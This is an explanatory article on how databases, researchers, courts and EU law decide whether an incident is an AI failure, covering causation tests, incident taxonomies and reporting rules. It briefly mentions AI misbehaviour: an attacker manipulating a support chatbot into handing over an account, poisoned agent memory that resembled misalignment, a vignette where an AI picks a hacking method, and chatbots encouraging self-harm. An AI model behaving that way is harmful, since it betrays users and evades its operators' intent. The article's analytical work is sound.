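# Deciding when an incident counts as an AI failure rather than a human or system failure

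## What it means to call an incident an AI failure

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributed to harm or a near miss. For example, a driver-assistance system may steer a car into a barrier, or a chatbot may invent case law that ends up in a court filing. The person who records what failed may be the editor of a public incident database, a regulator, an accident investigator, a judge or a reporter. They can attribute the failure to the AI, to the people using it, or to the software, data and organisation around it. The choice matters because repairs, lawsuits and new rules tend to target whatever is blamed.

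The phrase "AI failure" conflates three questions: whether an AI system was involved in the event, whether it caused the harm, and who is responsible. People often treat a yes to the first as an answer to all three.

Involvement is the easiest claim to establish and the least informative. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), define an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. They count deliberate misuse as use, so a fraudster who clones a voice causes an AI incident even if the tool works perfectly. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, the handbook for a public archive of such events, warn their editors that calling a system "implicated"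 proves neither a technical defect nor unlawful conduct by its developer.

Responsibility is also a separate matter because it applies only to people and organisations, even when something else, such as an outdated record, helped cause a death. A hospital may be held responsible for a death in which every machine worked.

### The model and the system

Much of the disagreement over particular incidents arises because people mean different things by "the AI". The model is only the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions often left the boundary between model and system ambiguous. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists only of its trained parameters and their architecture,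 while a system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects everything.

Under that proposal, the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot) and any database the chatbot retrieves documents from are outside the model. Training data belongs with the model because it shapes the parameters, but data that arrives at run time is part of the wider system.

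It is less clear whether people are part of the system. Sun and colleagues note that the OECD's 2019 framework allowed a system's sensors and actuators to be human, so a credit-scoring program and the bank staff who approve the loan could together be one AI system. Atherton and McGregor also include operators and workflows. In this broad sense, an AI system is the model together with the interfaces, data, tools, permissions and people through which it acts. The broad sense suits incidents better because harm usually reaches someone through the parts outside the model.

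Three kinds of fault are borderline cases of AI failure. An integration fault is a defect in the connections, settings, permissions or serving software around a model. A data fault is wrong, missing or outdated input that a system processes as designed. Human error is a person's slip or misjudgement in building, configuring, supervising or using the system. None of these is a failure of the model, but each can be a failure of the AI system in the wide sense, so people who agree on all the facts of an incident can still disagree about whether "the AI" failed.

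Courts have already had to decide whether a fault lies in a model or in the system built around it. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues describe, the court convicted the developers of the AlienChat application of producing obscene material. It attributed the fault to the system's developer rather than the underlying model because system-level components had elicited the output. Engineers face the same question when they decide what to repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that carry memory from one task to the next, cites a study in which poisoned shared memory looked like misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Retraining the model in such a case would not remove the poisoned memory.

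No definition will perfectly separate AI failures from other failures. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, distinguish system factors from contextual ones, such as the tools available to an agent, but acknowledge that the distinction is not always clear. An agent's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, is part of the system, but it also encodes a goal that comes from the task.

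### The but-for test

The usual way to decide whether something caused a harm is to ask whether the harm would have occurred without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this but-for test is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. The AI Incident Database uses a version of it to screen submissions.

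To illustrate the test, suppose a hospital uses a model to rank the patients waiting in its emergency department. A man comes in with abdominal pain. The link to the laboratory supplies a normal blood value from that morning instead of a newer, alarming one, and the model ranks him as low priority based on the older value. The nurse, who has eleven other people waiting, accepts the ranking, and the man collapses two hours later.

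Without the model, the nurse would have assessed the man herself, noticed that he was grey and sweating, and sent him straight in. Without the data fault, the model would have received the new value and put him near the top of the list. If the nurse had not hurriedly accepted the ranking, she would have checked his blood pressure, distrusted the ranking and overridden it. In each case, a doctor would have seen him in time. All three factors were necessary for the harm, so they all count as causes under the test, which gives no basis for choosing among them.

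When several factors are each necessary for a harm and only jointly sufficient, courts commonly hold each wrongdoer fully liable. They also treat a later human act as breaking the causal chain from an earlier one only if, among other conditions, the later actor was highly culpable, usually by intending the harm but sometimes by recklessly risking it. Ordinary negligence is not enough, so the nurse's haste would not by itself clear the hospital or the software vendor.

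The test has weaknesses that matter more for AI than the simple version above suggests. Removing a factor means putting something in its place, and the test does not specify what. Without the model, the nurse might have looked at the man herself, as the story assumes. She might instead have filled in a paper scoring sheet from the same stale value, in which case he would still have waited and collapsed, and the model would not be a cause. Even with an agreed replacement, someone has to prove what would have followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defendant who destroys a life preserver on a tug before a crewman falls overboard. It is hard to prove whether anyone would have thrown the preserver in time and far enough to reach him.

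The test also counts too many things as causes. In the encyclopedia's example, Henry VIII's obesity was probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, but few historians would list it as a cause. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré answered that ordinary judgement separates causes from "mere conditions", and that this distinction is often one of fact rather than legal policy, a claim that *Causation Outside the Law* examines. The test can miss causes too. If two fires reach a house together and each is big enough to burn it down, the house would still have burned if either fire had been absent, so the test counts neither as a cause. The same problem would arise in a hospital with two ranking tools if both received the stale value and either one alone was enough to keep the man waiting. One solution is to ask whether a factor was a necessary part of some set of conditions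 sufficient for the harm. Each fire and each tool would then count as a cause.

None of these repairs lets someone triaging an incident identify a single culprit, but people pick one anyway. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 British and American participants a story in which a user and an AI system together cause bank accounts to be hacked, and asked them to rate how causal each was from 0 to 100. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user higher than the AI, 82 to 62. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose the method, they rated the AI higher, at about 80 to the user's 51.

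When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user as far more causal than the AI, even though they saw no significant difference between how likely the loss would have been without the user and without the AI. The but-for test doesn't explain that gap, and Carro and Lagnado point to perceived autonomy instead. In further experiments, participants rated the human as more causal even when human and AI performed the same action, and adding the developer to the story lowered the ratings for the user but not for the AI. These are reactions to one fictional crime, but they suggest that whether people call an incident an AI failure can depend on how independent the AI seemed and on who appears in the account.

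*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts the conference at which surgeons review bad outcomes without assigning blame. It rejects the "false choice" between attributing an event entirely to the AI and entirely to the clinician. Reviewers instead trace where risk entered and how it spread, from the input data through the output and its display to what the user did. In one illustrative case, an AI handles a refill request for methotrexate, which is known to be hazardous when taken daily instead of weekly. The medication history is incomplete and the pill bottle indicates daily use, and the AI relies on the bottle. The proposed remedies include a fixed software check on dosing frequency, a step for reconciling the patient's records, and a pharmacist's review. Two clinicians classified five such cases and agreed on all 20 judgements, but the cases were prepared vignettes,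 so this is weak evidence that reviewers would agree on messier ones.

### This event and this kind of event

The this-event question is whether a particular harm would have happened without the AI. The kind-of-event question is whether harm of that kind could also happen without any AI. In the triage case, the man would not have collapsed in the waiting room without the model, but tired nurses with paper charts can misjudge patients too. People who object to calling this case an AI failure will correctly point out that hospitals left sick people waiting long before they had ranking software, but that answers only the kind-of-event question.

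The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* uses the term "token causation" for claims about particular events, to distinguish them from general claims, such as how novocaine affects sensation. Similarly, a general claim that triage errors can happen without AI cannot show that this particular error would have happened without it.

The reverse pairing, in which a kind of event depends on AI but the particular event did not depend on the AI involved, is rarer, because an event that would have happened with no AI at all shows that its kind can happen without AI. The pairing can occur when another AI would have been used instead. Suppose a fraudster phones a mother in her daughter's cloned voice, and would have used a rival cloning tool if his usual one had been offline. Calls of that kind depend on AI, even though this call did not depend on the particular tool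 he used.

Whether a kind of incident requires AI depends on how specifically one describes it. "A patient waits too long" can happen without AI, but no tired nurse could cause "one stale field misranks every patient with a morning blood test, on the same day, in every hospital with the software." Lawyers face the same question when describing particular harms. To handle the two fires, some ask whether the house would have burned exactly where, when and how it did without one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a specific enough description seems to make everything a cause of everything else.

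Both questions have their uses. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) recommends basing decisions about releasing a model on marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds to what existing models and non-AI technologies already pose. That comparison is about a kind of event, which makes sense for policy but doesn't explain why one patient collapsed.

### What counts as a malfunction

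"Malfunction" can mean that a system departed from its specification, that it departed from what people could reasonably expect of it, or, most loosely, that it did harm while working as designed. The triage model did not malfunction in the first sense, because its specification was to take the value it received and return a rank, and it did so. It did malfunction in the second sense, because a nurse could reasonably expect a triage tool to flag a blood value that was hours old, and this one did not. The laboratory link malfunctioned in the first sense if its designers required it to pass on the newest result. If they had chosen to refresh the values once each morning, the link also worked as designed, even though the man collapsed.

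A specification works well as the standard for a link of that sort but poorly for a trained model, because nobody writes down the correct output for every input. People usually have to judge the model by reasonable expectations instead, and reasonable people differ about what those are. Atherton and McGregor accept either standard. Their category of failure covers harmful behaviour that goes against the intended task or reasonable expectations. They class a deepfake scam as misuse even if the tool that made the deepfake worked as designed.

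Other ways of classifying incidents avoid the word "failure". *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, sorts each by whether the use that led to harm fitted the system's intended purpose, regardless of whether the system worked. It therefore counts harm from a system's errors, bias or design as harm from intended use. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a guide to investigating AI systems after an incident, lists attacks such as data poisoning among the possible root causes. It also includes a null hypothesis in which a faithfully functioning model produces a harmful output without an attacker. An investigator who doesn't consider that possibility will keep looking for a defect or an attacker.

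### Why the answers differ

Databases, investigators, courts and journalists use different criteria for calling an incident an AI failure, partly because they serve different purposes. The AI Incident Database collects public allegations so that others can find patterns, and its editors do not judge whether each allegation is true. Safety investigators want to prevent the next accident, so they identify a probable cause and contributing factors without assigning legal fault. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* uses aviation as its example, where experts examine technical and human factors together and deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

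A court decides whether to punish someone or make them pay damages. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt what would have happened without the defendant's act. This is hard to prove when it depends on a nurse making a different decision or a model being run on different data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on whether an incident report should support a full causal analysis or only flag an event that deserves one.

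People who classify incidents have different evidence as well as different purposes. An investigator inside the company that built a model can compare its parameters with a known good copy or trace a behaviour to particular training examples, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* ties confidence in a finding to that kind of access. Journalists seldom have it. Their reports can be more independent than a company's own account, as Atherton and McGregor observe, while relying on partial access or anonymous sources. Three different accounts of the triage case could all be right: a newspaper might report an AI error within days, an investigator might later trace the incident to the laboratory link, and a court might eventually hold the hospital liable for leaving one nurse with twelve patients.

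## How incident databases decide that AI was involved

The editor of an incident database would usually have to decide from the newspaper report alone whether to include the triage case. Researchers who study how AI fails then work from the entries that editors accept.

### The AI Incident Database's test

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020 with a single category, the incident. Two years later, its editors had a backlog of reports that did not fit. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) give the example of at least nine reports about facial recognition at checkpoints where Israeli forces screen Palestinians. The editors knew of no misidentification, so they had no event to record. They could have treated the system's existence as a privacy violation, but the case might then have failed the but-for requirement,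 because removing the software might not remove the harms that the checkpoint's human staff impose.

The AI Incident Database's editors added two categories. An "issue" is a harm that has not yet occurred or been detected, and a "variant" is an event that repeats a known incident, with the same system and similar causes and harms. The editors describe their criteria as adaptive. They accept or reject reports under a set of rules that keeps growing, because nobody has drawn clear lines between algorithms, intelligence and the harms they may cause.

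Atherton and McGregor published the current rules, version 2 of their guide, on 1 October 2026. An editor asks five questions of each submission:

1. Is there a specific event, as opposed to a trend or a general criticism?
2. Is an AI system identifiable, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did that system help to produce the harm?
4. Was there harm, or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
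5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

Atherton and McGregor use a but-for test of causation, asking whether "this specific harm" would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. "Probably" is a much lower standard of proof than a criminal court's, which suits editors who work from news reports. "Substantially the same way" is more open to disagreement. If the man would have collapsed in the same waiting room an hour later without the model, one editor could call that the same harm and another could disagree.

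A system that passes this test is "implicated", meaning that it played an important role but was not necessarily the sole or even the dominant cause. Responsibility may be spread across developers, deployers, operators, institutions and users. An editor can therefore record the triage case without contradicting the engineer who blames the laboratory link. The record's four core fields cover the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed or nearly harmed parties and the implicated systems, but not the cause.

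Atherton and McGregor classify an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury. A robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power meets this test, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard worked. The rule can be hard to apply because the guide's broad definition of an AI system can include human operators. If the triage nurse had overridden the ranking in time, an editor could have treated her either as an outside rescuer or as a safeguard that the hospital had built in.

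The guide also offers three views of an incident: misuse, failure and security. In a security incident, an attacker exploits a vulnerability or unsafe permissions, for instance by manipulating a support chatbot into handing over someone's account. The three can overlap. In the chatbot case, the attacker also misused the chatbot, and the incident is a failure too because a customer could reasonably expect the chatbot not to give her account away. Anyone counting "failures" in the database has to decide how to treat such cases.

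### What the editors leave out

The database's exclusions show more clearly than its definition how the editors understand causation. Suppose a company's AI programme exposes employee data because of conventional access controls, and no AI component caused the exposure. Atherton and McGregor exclude this case because AI is the purpose of the programme and not the mechanism of the harm. A literal but-for test, by contrast, might well include it, because if the company gathered the data only to train a model, there would have been nothing to leak without the AI project.

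Editors also exclude routine outages, even when thousands of users report that a chatbot is down. An outage counts as an incident only if it has a documented consequence, such as an interruption of emergency care or a material financial loss, and Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to treat scale as a substitute for harm. If a legal tool invents a citation, editors would normally treat it as a product error when a lawyer catches it in a private draft, but as an incident when the lawyer files the draft in court. The model made the same mistake in both cases, so the database can show how often such mistakes reach someone and become public, but not how often models make them.

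The editors record allegations without adjudicating them, so their rules call for "reportedly" or "allegedly" until a regulator or court formally finds a violation. They keep this wording if a case settles without an admission. Researchers should read an incident's title as a summary of what sources support, not as a finding of technical causation.

Under another rule, editors should pause or revise a record if later reporting undermines a core premise, for example because a forensic report turns out to be forged. If the evidence no longer supports any AI involvement, they may have to reclassify or remove the record. This rule covers only whether AI was involved, however. If an investigator later traced the triage case to the laboratory link, the record would stay, perhaps with a new report attached, because the model would still have passed on a bad ranking.

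### The OECD's definition and its monitor

The OECD's definition is looser about causes, since an AI system can lead to harm "directly or indirectly". It has no explicit but-for test and does not require the AI's role to be important. It is more specific about harm, which can be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, harm to property, communities or the environment, or a breach of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard", which is roughly what the AI Incident Database calls an issue.

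The OECD applies this definition with an automated pipeline, described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The pipeline starts with Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into events. About 1,000 of these events a day carry AI-related tags such as "machine learning" or "self-driving car". A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads each event's summary and discards events that seem unrelated. A larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.

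The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If the summary suggested an incident but two of its three articles are classified as hazards, the event becomes a hazard. Another model, o3-mini, uses three articles, chosen by their outlets' reputation, to write the title and summary and record the type of harm and severity. It also compares the new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges duplicates. The OECD says in one place that this process yields about 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another about 30.

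This method covers far more news than a few human editors could read, but it is a poor way to settle who or what caused an event. A vote among articles measures how outlets described the event. If most of them repeated the same company statement, the vote would count that statement many times.

Timing is a bigger problem for disputed cases. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD expects later ones to be misclassified as separate events. The model writes the summary when the event enters the monitor, so news six months later that an investigation had cleared the AI would be more likely to create a second entry than to correct the first. The OECD does not independently verify the news it draws on. It plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, and it is developing a way for people to submit incidents under its common reporting framework. Rulings would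 help most, since they usually follow an examination of the evidence.

### Three taxonomies that code cause

Deciding that AI was involved in an incident does not establish what went wrong. Three groups of researchers have added labels for this to the AI Incident Database's entries, and they ask quite different questions.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out the AI harm framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The framework counts a case as AI harm only if an entity experienced a harm event or harm issue that can be "directly linked" to an AI system's behaviour. The AI need not be the only cause, but being part of a system that caused harm is not enough.

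In Delhi in 2017, a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as an AI harm, because the train's AI functions did nothing to cause the crash. They do count the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, in which the car's model was slow to recognise a pedestrian.

Whether the Delhi crash counts as an AI harm depends on which change one imagines. A driver in the cab might have stopped the train, so the crash could be called an AI harm if the comparison is with a train without AI. But if one imagines the same AI behaving differently, there may be no behaviour to change. Hoffmann and Frase allow for both comparisons, since they ask whether the harm would have been avoided if the system had not been involved or had behaved differently. In the Delhi case, however, they look only at what the AI functions did.

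In the triage case, the results of the two versions can be reversed. If the alternative was the paper scoring sheet, removing the model would have changed nothing, but a model that flagged the value as hours old would have got the man seen.

CSET's annotators fill in a form with about 60 fields. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, they record whether an AI system was involved and whether the technology "can be directly and clearly linked" to the outcome, answering yes, no or maybe. A yes requires that the harm "may not have occurred" if the technology had acted differently. This is easier to satisfy than the framework's wording, "would not have occurred". The annotators also record how far the system operated without human oversight and whether someone built or deployed it to do harm.

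An earlier edition of the taxonomy had a field for causes. On the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, which covers 100 incidents, annotators chose "specification" for 45, meaning that the system did not behave as its designer or operator intended. They chose "robustness" for 35, where the surroundings or inputs made the system unsafe, and "assurance" for 16, where people could not adequately monitor or control it. The cause was unknown or unclear for 22. The field covered only factors "within" the AI system, so an annotator could have coded the stale blood value as a robustness failure but had no label for a nurse's workload of twelve patients. The second edition has no equivalent field.

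The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers the technology in more detail. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, start from the problem that outsiders seldom know an incident's exact cause. An annotator first records what the system was for, which is usually clear from the news report. She then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal, and uses their labels and her own expertise to infer the technology and the likely technical failure. She marks each label as "known" (almost certain) or "potential" (probable) and attaches the passage that supports it.

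In the taxonomy's worked example, Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" and Israeli police arrested him. The labels for the failure are distributional bias and limited training data. Both are plausible, but the taxonomy codes only technical causes, so it has no place for the police officers' decision to arrest a man based on a machine translation. Using earlier incidents to label new ones is also risky, because a wrong label on one translation failure can make the same label look more likely on the next.

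In the first 41 incidents, 51.32 per cent of the labels were only potential, and each incident had an average of 3.78 technical failure causes. Even expert annotators who looked only at the technology were therefore unsure of about half their labels and rarely found just one cause. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known failure is now generalisation failure, with 68 incidents, followed by unsafe exposure or access, with 47.

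The causal taxonomy in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) repository of AI risks allows only one main cause. Its "entity" field records whether a source presents that cause as AI, a human or something else, and two other fields record intent and timing. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists 699 incidents under AI, 281 under human and 8 under other, using labels that Simon Mylius generated automatically. By these labels, 71 per cent of the incidents appear to be AI failures.

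The other fields make that figure hard to accept. Of the same 988 incidents, 416 are labelled as having an intentional outcome. Even if every incident with "human" or "other" as its main cause were intentional, at least 127 incidents would be labelled both "AI" and "intentional". The definition of "intentional" includes systems that someone programmed to deceive, so the "AI" label must cover some harms that people wanted.

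The fields that bear on cause compare as follows.

| | CSET, second edition | Goals, Methods and Failures | MIT causal taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | Yes, no or maybe | Takes it as given | Takes it as given |
| Link between AI and harm | Direct and clear link: yes, no or maybe | Technical failures that contributed, each known or potential | Main cause: AI, human or other |
| Number of causes | No field for type of cause | As many as apply | One |
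| Human part | Level of human oversight; whether someone meant the system to do harm | None | "Human" as main cause; intent |
| Timing of the cause | No field | No field | Before or after deployment, or other |
| Who codes | Two annotators, then peer review | Experts at first, with plans for crowdsourcing | Software |
| Incidents coded | Nearly 300 | 188 by 2024 | 988 |

Different classification schemes can attribute the same fact to the AI or to humans. If developers choose poor training data, a GMF annotator can record a limited dataset, which is a technical failure of the AI. The MIT definitions give this choice as an example of a human cause. For the triage case, CSET's annotators would probably record a direct link, since the ranking led to the wait. In the MIT scheme, one coder could choose "AI" because the model produced the ranking, another could choose "human" because the nurse accepted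 it, and a third could choose "other" because the fault lay in the laboratory link.

### How far coders agree

To guard against careless labels, CSET has two annotators classify every incident independently, colleagues review the result, and a random selection goes through a further check. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, report that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. Pittaras and McGregor proposed treating disagreement as information, because they thought annotators disagree most about systems that are opaque and hard to diagnose. Neither group gives a figure for how much annotators disagree.

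Two studies from 2026 did measure agreement. In one of them, *Whose Risks Count?*, a large language model, Claude Opus 5.5, coded incidents alongside a smaller model. On a sample of 100, its labels matched a human coder's with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, which is very high on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the labels covered only the type of risk, the AI subject, the layer at which the impact fell, and the organisation that provided or deployed the system. Reliably identifying the provider from a news story is not evidence that a model can work out why the system failed.

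*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) measured agreement on how the system failed, as well as on the category of harm. Two people independently coded 150 of its 1,331 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the category of harm but only moderate on how the system failed, where Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between coders, fell below the conventional threshold of 0.80. The study treats every finding that depends on the failure codes as provisional. The coders later settled their disagreements by discussion, which gives the dataset one answer per incident but does not make that answer more likely to be true.

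Harm is easier to code than failure because news reports nearly always describe the harm but often omit the mechanism. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of two vehicle collisions that a taxonomy might code identically, as physical injury from a shift to conditions the system had not met in training. The collisions nevertheless had different triggers in the environment, and the systems failed in different ways. The paper suggests that investigators with more information than the public usually gets could even find out whether the instructions given to human raters had biased the feedback that shaped a model.

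The coding rule can matter as much as the coders' care. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, hand-coded 499 incidents from two databases. After training together on a tenth of the data, two of them coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. The team found that "use-related issues" caused most of the incidents and that malicious use was common. That seems to contradict the MIT labels, which give AI as the main cause in 71 per cent of cases.

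Part of the gap arises because Li and colleagues looked only at incidents involving generative AI, which is well suited to scams and fake images. They also used a different rule, recording the technical or user issue that contributed "most proximally" to the harm, and users' actions tend to be closer to the harm than developers' actions. Applied strictly to the triage case, that rule would select the nurse's acceptance of the ranking over anything the model or the laboratory link did.

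When Li and colleagues could not tell from a report whether harm had occurred, they also imagined the worst case and coded that. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they assumed the decision was wrong. This is a reasonable way to study possible risks, but it means some of the 499 are not known to have harmed anyone.

### Whether broad inclusion inflates the count

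Broad rules can make AI failures seem more common than they are. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a 2025 study by CSET, counted more than 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database, 279 of them added since the start of that year. The total includes scams in which the tool did what the scammer wanted, and accidents in which the AI was one cause among several.

CSET's narrower definition gives some idea of the difference this makes. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page counts sector labels for all the incidents CSET coded, and again for those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm. The total falls from 268 labels to 174, or by 35 per cent, though one incident can have several labels. Sectors also compare differently in the two lists, because transport drops by a quarter, from 28 to 21, while health and social work drops from 15 to 7 and education from 15 to 6. Causation does not explain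 all of this, because an incident can also fail the definition if the system was not AI or if nobody identifiable suffered harm.

Even with a perfect definition, a count of entries would not measure how dangerous AI is. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that such counts combine how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often using it does harm. They looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in American users. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025.

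But some entries covered a great many conversations, and one drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the 2024 entries represented 2 harmful conversations and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025. Neither the sixfold rise in entries nor the rise of at least five-thousandfold in conversations shows how much worse chatbots became, because a single company's disclosure can change the total. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately, and not classifying a trend when the evidence is too weak.

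One argument for broad inclusion is that a narrow rule can hide failures of whole systems. In the Delhi crash, for example, the operator of a driverless train had a maintenance routine that could leave it without brakes and with nobody in the cab. Other operators of driverless trains would want to know that, whether or not the AI functions malfunctioned. The GMF taxonomy has a similar limitation. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that it fits poorly when AI does harm without any technical failure, as in deepfakes or harms spread across a whole society. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the AI Incident Database's main intended readers are corporate product managers, risk officers and engineers. They decide how a system will be staffed and connected, so they would miss a good deal if editors kept only the cases in which a model erred.

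The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since the objection is about what people infer from a total and the defence is about which events remain available for study. Researchers can filter out an entry they think has little to do with AI, but they cannot study an event that an editor rejected. This favours including doubtful cases, as long as people who quote the totals do not present them as counts of AI failures. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against treating incident counts as comparative safety rates without a measure of exposure, and add that a company with many entries may simply have many products.

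Filtering is only as reliable as the labels, though, and coders agree least on the labels for cause. Better evidence would help, and Paeth and colleagues note that developers and deployers usually know more than outsiders about how a system was set up and used. But the researchers expect gaps even under mandatory reporting. A company may not have logged the relevant inputs, someone may have destroyed or corrupted the logs, and even complete records may not show what would have happened without the AI.

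## What reporting laws require before an incident counts

Companies hold much of the evidence that database editors lack, and some laws require them to disclose part of it. These laws differ in which events trigger a report. The European Union (EU) has chosen a causal test, so a company will have to report certain harms if its AI system led to them. The American road-safety regulator requires reports of serious crashes if an automated driving system was on at the time or seconds before, whatever caused the crash. California and New York combine elements of both approaches in their laws for developers of the most capable models.

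### The European Union's causal test

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The wording is close to the OECD's definition. Under Article 73, the provider (roughly, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must report such incidents to a national authority, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products.

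The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains what "indirectly" covers. An incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. This but-for test has about the same standard of proof as the AI Incident Database's, but the provider considers what would have happened without the malfunction, while the database's editors consider what would have happened without any contribution from the system.

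The difference would matter in the triage case if the hospital's alternative was the paper scoring sheet. Under the Commission's wording, the bad ranking caused the man's collapse no matter how poorly the sheet would have performed.

The European Commission gives four examples of indirect causation, and in each of them a person or organisation acts on a wrong output:

- A system misreads a medical image, and a physician makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision that harms the patient.
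- A credit-scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable, and the lender refuses the loan.
- A system classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.
- A recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who passed.

The third is nearly the triage case. A vendor could not escape reporting just by pointing out that a nurse made the final decision.

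Under the draft, however, indirect causation should cover only cases in which people used the system for its intended purpose, or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and the incident was not due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". It is debatable whether the nurse's error was unexpected. Any designer should expect a busy nurse to accept a ranking from a tool that is usually right, but the vendor could reply that its manual told her to check the patient's blood pressure first.

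The vendor could also argue that its product never malfunctioned. In its draft, the Commission describes a malfunction as a function that does not perform as intended, or a failure to reach the performance promised in the technical documentation, and lists "misclassifications" as an example. The man's ranking was wrong for him but correct for the data, and the Commission does not explain which of the two a classification should be judged against. Outages are covered more clearly because the same list includes "temporary system downtime", so an outage can be the start of a serious incident if it leads to one of the four harms.

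Incidents involving some products fall under other laws. If the triage model counted as a medical device, Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental rights, and the EU's Medical Device Regulation would govern the man's injury. That regulation's definition of an incident, which the Commission quotes in a footnote, includes "use-error due to ergonomic features". If the screen hid the age of the blood value, the nurse's mistake would count as an incident with the device. Article 73 does not apply to cars at all, because the EU regulates them under separate vehicle laws.

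### Reporting before the cause is known

A provider does not have to prove the cause before it reports. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the deadlines start once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider then has at most 15 days to report, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests across several member states. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

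Under the Commission's draft, the reporting period starts when the provider "becomes aware of the serious incident". This may not be stricter in practice, because an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider that was slow to look for a causal link could claim that it was not yet aware of a serious incident.

Two other rules make such delay harder. A deployer, such as the hospital, that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider and the authorities immediately, which the Commission takes to mean within 24 hours. A hospital facing questions about its staffing has a strong reason to report a vendor's bad ranking. The provider must also investigate without delay, and until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft mentions software updates, configuration changes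 and modified log files. If the vendor repaired the laboratory link the next morning, it could destroy the best evidence that the link was at fault.

None of this is settled in practice. The Commission opened a consultation on the draft in September 2025 and had not published a final version a year later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The starting date has also moved. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the sections of the AI Act that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do.

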